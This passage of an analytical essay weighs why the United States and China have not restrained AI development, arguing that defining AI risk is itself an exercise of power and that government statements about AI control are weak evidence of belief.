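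Different priorities better explain why the two sides have failed to agree than why neither has held back. A government that feared losing control of its own AI could slow down without persuading anyone else to fear the same dangers. Priorities matter more once the two sides try to write rules together, because a text about cyberattacks would satisfy the Chinese regulators without addressing what Amodei or Bengio fear most.

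On this evidence, the wish to win and distrust of the other side are the best-supported explanations, and expert disagreement probably makes both easier to act on. Trump's change of position also supports this view. He rejected guardrails in September but accepted "minimum" ones in November, although scientists still disagreed. He may have been responding to events, to Xi or to the needs of a summit.

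### The argument that defining a risk is an exercise of power

Some Chinese analysts would object to how this debate begins. They argue that deciding what counts as an AI risk is a use of power, because it determines who has to stop and who gets to judge.

The argument is strong. Suppose an international committee decided that the greatest danger came from training models with more than a certain amount of computing power. A country that already had such models might keep them, while one still building them would have to stop. If the committee decided instead that the greatest danger was secret models that outsiders can't inspect, most of the leading American companies would be in trouble, and the Chinese companies that publish their models would look responsible. Both definitions concern real dangers, but each favours one side.

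Amodei's essay was a good example for the argument because it combined a safety warning with measures for keeping China behind. Xiao Qian, a vice-dean at Tsinghua University whose institute took part in the unofficial talks, told Olcott and colleagues that Chinese safety experts wanted to work with the United States and were worried and disappointed by the essay. She said that linking the issue to national security made cooperation harder. Her complaint deserves more weight than the one in Global Times because she accepts that advanced AI needs managing and was already trying to cooperate.

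Amodei's defenders can reply that Washington would never support a slowdown that didn't protect America's lead, and that such a slowdown might let a less careful developer take the lead. They can also point out that he asked American companies to slow down, which would be a strange request if he were seeking a commercial advantage. Both replies are reasonable, but they give Beijing little reason to accept staying behind the United States permanently.

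The argument about power also applies to China. When its regulators treat politically sensitive content as a leading AI risk, they are using the idea of safety to protect the Party's authority. Beijing supports rules made at the United Nations, and Washington objects to them. Both positions serve national interests, since China can expect many votes at the UN and the United States leads the industry.

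The argument explains why the same warning can be persuasive from a Chinese scientist and useless from an American chief executive. It does not settle whether AI might escape control, since a warning about cigarettes is true even if a tobacco company's rival profits from it. Restraint would be easier to promote if the definition of the danger required both countries to give something up, or if scientists from both had written the definition before either government knew whom it would favour.

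### Why public statements are weak evidence of belief

Governments make statements about AI for an audience. A person close to Chinese regulators told Olcott and colleagues that the security ministry's September warning was a signal to the United States that there was room to talk at the coming summit. If so, diplomacy determined the timing, and the warning may be better evidence of what Beijing wanted from Trump than of what its officials feared. The ministry may still have believed what it said.

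A state that intends to race gains by frightening its rival, so American officials have a reason to discount Xi's calls for human control, even if he is genuinely alarmed. Trump's confidence is just as hard to interpret, because a president who privately feared the technology might still boast about leading it to reassure voters and investors or to avoid looking weak before a negotiation.

The wording is also vague. Officials can call for keeping AI "under human control" without saying how likely they think a loss of control is or committing to any particular limit. Even Trump's "minimum guardrails" could mean anything from a ban on AI that improves itself to a hotline.

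Actions that require sacrifice would be better evidence, but they also need careful interpretation. A government would restrict a rival's chips if it only wanted to win, but it might also do so if it feared that a careless rival would lose control. A limit on its own companies would be much harder to explain without some belief in the danger. So far Washington has invited its companies to submit their models for testing but has not required it, and the companies that slowed down in September did so voluntarily.
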